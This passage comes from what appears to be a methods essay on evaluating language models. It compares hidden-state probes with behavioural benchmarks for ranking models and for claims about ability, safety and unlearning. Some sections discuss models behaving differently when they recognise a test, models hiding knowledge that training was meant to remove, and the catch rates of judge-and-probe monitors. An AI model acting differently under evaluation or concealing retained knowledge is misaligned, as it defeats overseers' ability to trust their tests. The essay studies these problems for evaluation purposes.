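One of their examples is BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

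All these tests are behavioural. A probe differs from a benchmark much more than one answer format differs from another, so we should expect some disagreement between probes and benchmarks even if both are valid. Other researchers have also begun to use the matrix for language models, but without probes. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix whose methods are direct prompts, paraphrases and prompts in another language. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two personality questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske would count agreement between such similar methods as closer to reliability than to validity.

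The matrix also assumes that the constructs exist in the models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models 13 tasks from human psychology, sorted into five groups such as working memory and social reasoning. When they predicted how models from a new family would do on each task, scores on other tasks from the same group were no more reliably helpful than scores from random groups of tasks. Two tests that measure working memory in people may therefore have little in common when a model takes them.

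### When both methods are right

Two detectors can disagree because they measure different things. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, studied 720 replies from language models, half of them written under prompts designed to induce behaviours such as flattery. Only 61% of those prompts produced the intended behaviour. Shin compared a large language model acting as a judge with a probe on the hidden states of a small auditing model that read the replies. The table gives their AUROCs.

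| Detector | Did the prompt try to induce the behaviour? | Did the reply show the behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.804 | 0.690 |
| Judge answering yes or no | 0.718 | 0.811 |
| Judge giving a confidence score | 0.834 | 0.958 |

The probe was better than the yes-or-no judge at detecting the prompt, but worse at detecting the behaviour. When the judge gave a confidence score instead, it roughly matched the probe on the prompt and was much better on the behaviour. So the better detector depended on both what was being detected and how the judge answered. The judge's lead on the behaviour may be overstated, because another language model decided which replies showed the behaviour.

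### What disagreement costs

How much weak agreement matters in practice depends on the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls decision accuracy. In the Holmes comparisons, tau was 0.05 between probes and prompted grammar tests, and 0.78 between reasoning probes and the leaderboard. The table shows what each value would mean for someone who ranks 20 models with a probe instead of a benchmark.

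| | Tau = 0.05 | Tau = 0.78 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in the same order | 52.5% | 89% |
| Pairs in opposite orders, out of 190 | 90 | 21 |
| Benchmark accuracy of the probe's top model, compared with the average model | 0.7 points higher | 8.8 points higher |

The last row assumes that the scores follow bell curves and that benchmark accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 20 models would be about 9.3 points above average. Choosing the model with the best probe score gains nearly all of that when tau is 0.78, but is little better than picking at random when tau is 0.05.

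These losses are real only if the benchmark ranking is right. If both tests are meant to rank models on the same construct, at least one of them is wrong about each of the 90 pairs, and tau doesn't show which. In the Holmes comparison, most of the prompted scores were below the random baseline, so choosing by benchmark would have been a poor alternative.

### Three positions on which evidence to trust

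Agarwal and colleagues want targeted behavioural tests to be the gold standard for grammar. They argue that a good model should find grammatical sentences more probable than ungrammatical ones, that BLiMP tests this directly, and that probe scores didn't predict the results. This is a good argument for using BLiMP to find out which sentences a model prefers, but a weaker one for using it to find out what a model represents, because a model could get many pairs right with a shortcut.

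Weak agreement doesn't settle whether models use the syntax that probes recover, though Agarwal and colleagues also argue that their result makes the question unnecessary. Suppose that all 32 models relied on sentence structure about equally, and that their BLiMP scores differed because some knew more irregular verbs. Probe scores wouldn't predict BLiMP scores, even though every model used the structure. Researchers could detect that reliance only by intervening to remove the structure, which would damage every model's performance.

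Hu and Levy quote the linguist Roni Katzir's view that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so any failure is a failure of competence. The small Qwen3 model that answered YES to every logic question is a counterexample, because moving its cutoff made it much more accurate without changing the model. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. By that definition, BLiMP tests competence even though it is a behavioural benchmark.

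Waldis and colleagues, who built Holmes, consider probing indispensable because prompted tests mix knowledge of language with the ability to follow instructions. This is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone, but it doesn't show that an evaluator needs probes, because comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences also avoids instructions.

Nayan and colleagues reject any single score for evaluation awareness as a guide to how safely a model will behave in real use. Their evidence that evaluation awareness consists of separate abilities is limited, but their conclusion doesn't depend on that evidence. A score can stand in for safety in real use only after someone has shown that the score predicts it, and their experiments didn't observe any models in deployment. They still see a role for probes as a diagnostic tool once a model has passed behavioural checks.

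These positions concern different claims, and an evaluator can accept part of each. The next table shows what each combination of results would mean for four common claims. In the safety row, a high probe score means the probe finds signs that the model recognises the test.

| Claim | Good behaviour, high probe score | Good behaviour, low probe score | Poor behaviour, high probe score | Poor behaviour, low probe score |
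| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model suits a task | Supported | Supported | Not supported yet; try other prompts or fine-tuning | Not supported |
| The model lacks an ability | Almost certainly false | Probably false; check for leaked questions and shortcuts | Unproven, because relevant information is present | Supported if stronger attempts also fail |
| The model is safe | Unproven, because it may behave well only in tests | Supported only for conditions like those tested | False | False |
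| Training removed some knowledge | False | False, unless the model is guessing well | Unproven; the model may be hiding the knowledge | Supported if the knowledge doesn't return easily |

### Choosing a model for a task

Someone choosing a model needs a behavioural test with the prompts, tools and answer format they will use. A linguist may see a failure to follow the format as noise, but it is part of the task for a company whose software has to read the answers. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about people when they wrote that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure.

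Choosing a model by its probe score can favour a kind that does worse at the task it is needed for. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested how well text-embedding models handle numbers. A linear probe recovered numbers more accurately from models built on encoders, but those built on large language models were better at finding the text with the right number.

A probe score is useful if the probe will be part of the finished system. For example, a search company that labels documents with a relevance probe like those of Bernardelle and colleagues should choose the model whose probe works best.

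Tau can also mislead here, because a buyer usually cares only about the top few models. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared native and proxy rankings of 29 models and found that the strongest models kept their order, while middling and weaker ones often swapped places. It therefore also reports how many models the two rankings share in their top three and in their top five.

### Claiming that an ability is absent

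A behavioural test is enough to show that a model failed a set of tasks with a particular prompt. Saying that the model can't do the tasks is a much stronger claim. To support it, the evaluator has to try several prompts, correct any misplaced threshold, give worked examples and fine-tune the model, and the probe has to pass a positive control.

Fine-tuning matters most when other people can do it too, as with any open-weight model. In the number-comparison study by Yuchi and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy from near chance to 94.4%.

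Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so this doesn't prove that Llama 2 could already compare the numbers. The fewer examples fine-tuning takes, the more likely the ability was already there. The difference hardly matters for judging what someone could do with the model, because they could get the ability by fine-tuning it in either case.

### Claiming that a model is safe

The evaluator should first say what "safe" means, because a single safety score could hide tradeoffs. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that sound harmful.

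The main evidence should be behaviour under conditions as close as possible to real use. Nayan and colleagues recommend giving the model matched prompts that differ only in how much they look like a test, and measuring

$$\text{gap} = |S_1 - S_2|,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the same safety score under the two conditions. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, firmly refused 16.5% of requests described as real and 10.7% of the same requests described as hypothetical, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. To estimate noise in a related experiment, they compared results for identical harmless prompts, and compliance differed by at most 0.83 points.

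A small gap is reassuring only about the differences the evaluator thought to test. A probe can help find others, but finding a signal for "this is a test" doesn't show how it affects the model's behaviour. The usual worry is that models behave more safely when they recognise a test, but Nayan and colleagues found the opposite when they steered the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful requests succeeded more often when the states were pushed towards "evaluation" and less often when they were pushed towards "deployment".

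Weak agreement between two detectors can help in monitoring a model in use, because each may catch what the other misses. In Shin's data, the judge caught 72% of the replies that showed the behaviour and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the others. The table applies Shin's rates to an invented set of 10,000 replies, 100 of which show the behaviour.

| Rule | Bad replies caught | Good replies flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
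| Judge alone | 72 | 40 |
| Flag if either detector does | 88 | 2,505 |
| Flag only if both do | 51 | 0 |

The second rule makes sense if missing a bad reply is very harmful and someone can check 2,600 flagged replies. The third suits an automatic penalty. It flagged none of the good replies it was tested on, but there were only 495 of them, so the true rate of wrong flags could be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 good replies in this example.

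### Claiming that training removed knowledge

A developer may train a model to forget something, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. If the model stops giving the right answers, it may have lost the knowledge or just learned not to reveal it. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, so the claim that a model has forgotten something needs internal evidence more than the other claims do.

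*LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe to measure how much knowledge a model retains. It gives the model one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and fits the probe to distinguish the two using the model's hidden states. The measure is the average probability, according to the probe, that the correct answers in a test set are correct.

The evaluator should report the AUROC alongside the probe's average score, because a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.9 would score 0.9 without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The incorrect answers come from the model's own output where possible, so the probe might be detecting which answers the model is likely to write. If training had taught the model to avoid the correct answers, this difference in likelihood alone could make the correct and incorrect answers easy to separate. A baseline using only the probability the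 model assigns to each answer would show how much of the score this difference explains.

The evaluator also needs to compare against a model that never learned the facts, because a probe may score above chance even on that model. Suppose, in an invented example, that the probe's AUROC is 0.90 before the training, 0.84 afterwards, and 0.60 in a similar model that never saw the facts. The training has removed only 0.06 of the 0.30 difference, or a fifth. The evaluator should fit a new probe to each model, since training can move information to a different direction that the old probe doesn't detect.

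Even a low score on a new probe does not establish that the knowledge is gone. A further test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and ask about the rest. If it can now answer correctly, and a model that never saw those remaining facts can't do so after the same retraining, the knowledge was still in the first model.

### A reporting template

Shin argues that a detection score means little unless the researcher also states which detector produced it, what that detector was meant to detect, and the form of its output. A comparison between a probe and a benchmark needs the same details for both tests, along with evidence of how well they agree. The template below uses Manek's eleven models as an example.

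| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The probe can replace the prompt for ranking models by how well they tell tests from real use |
| Construct | Telling evaluation items from deployment items |
| Behavioural score | Accuracy on 400 items with one prompt, using a text search for the answer; 60% of replies usable for Llama 3.2 1B, and at least 97.5% for the others |
| Probe score | AUROC of a difference-of-averages probe on the same 400 items, at the layer that did best on them |
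| Models | 11 open-weight models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Agreement | 24 of 55 pairs; tau −0.13, 95% interval −0.55 to 0.35, treating models as independent |
| Agreement at the top | Two models in both top fives, when chance would give 2.3 |
| Reliability | About 0.9 for each score, counting only noise from the choice of items |
| Other tests | To add: a second behavioural test of the same construct, and a benchmark and a probe for a different one |
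| Causes of disagreement | Five models near chance; to add: the margin between the two answer words, and results with other prompts |
| Verdict | The data don't support the claim, and they don't show which ranking is wrong |

The row for other tests takes the most work, but Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores on all 56 benchmarks. A researcher could run a probe on the open-weight models in that set and compare its ranking with dozens of behavioural rankings, without rerunning the benchmarks.
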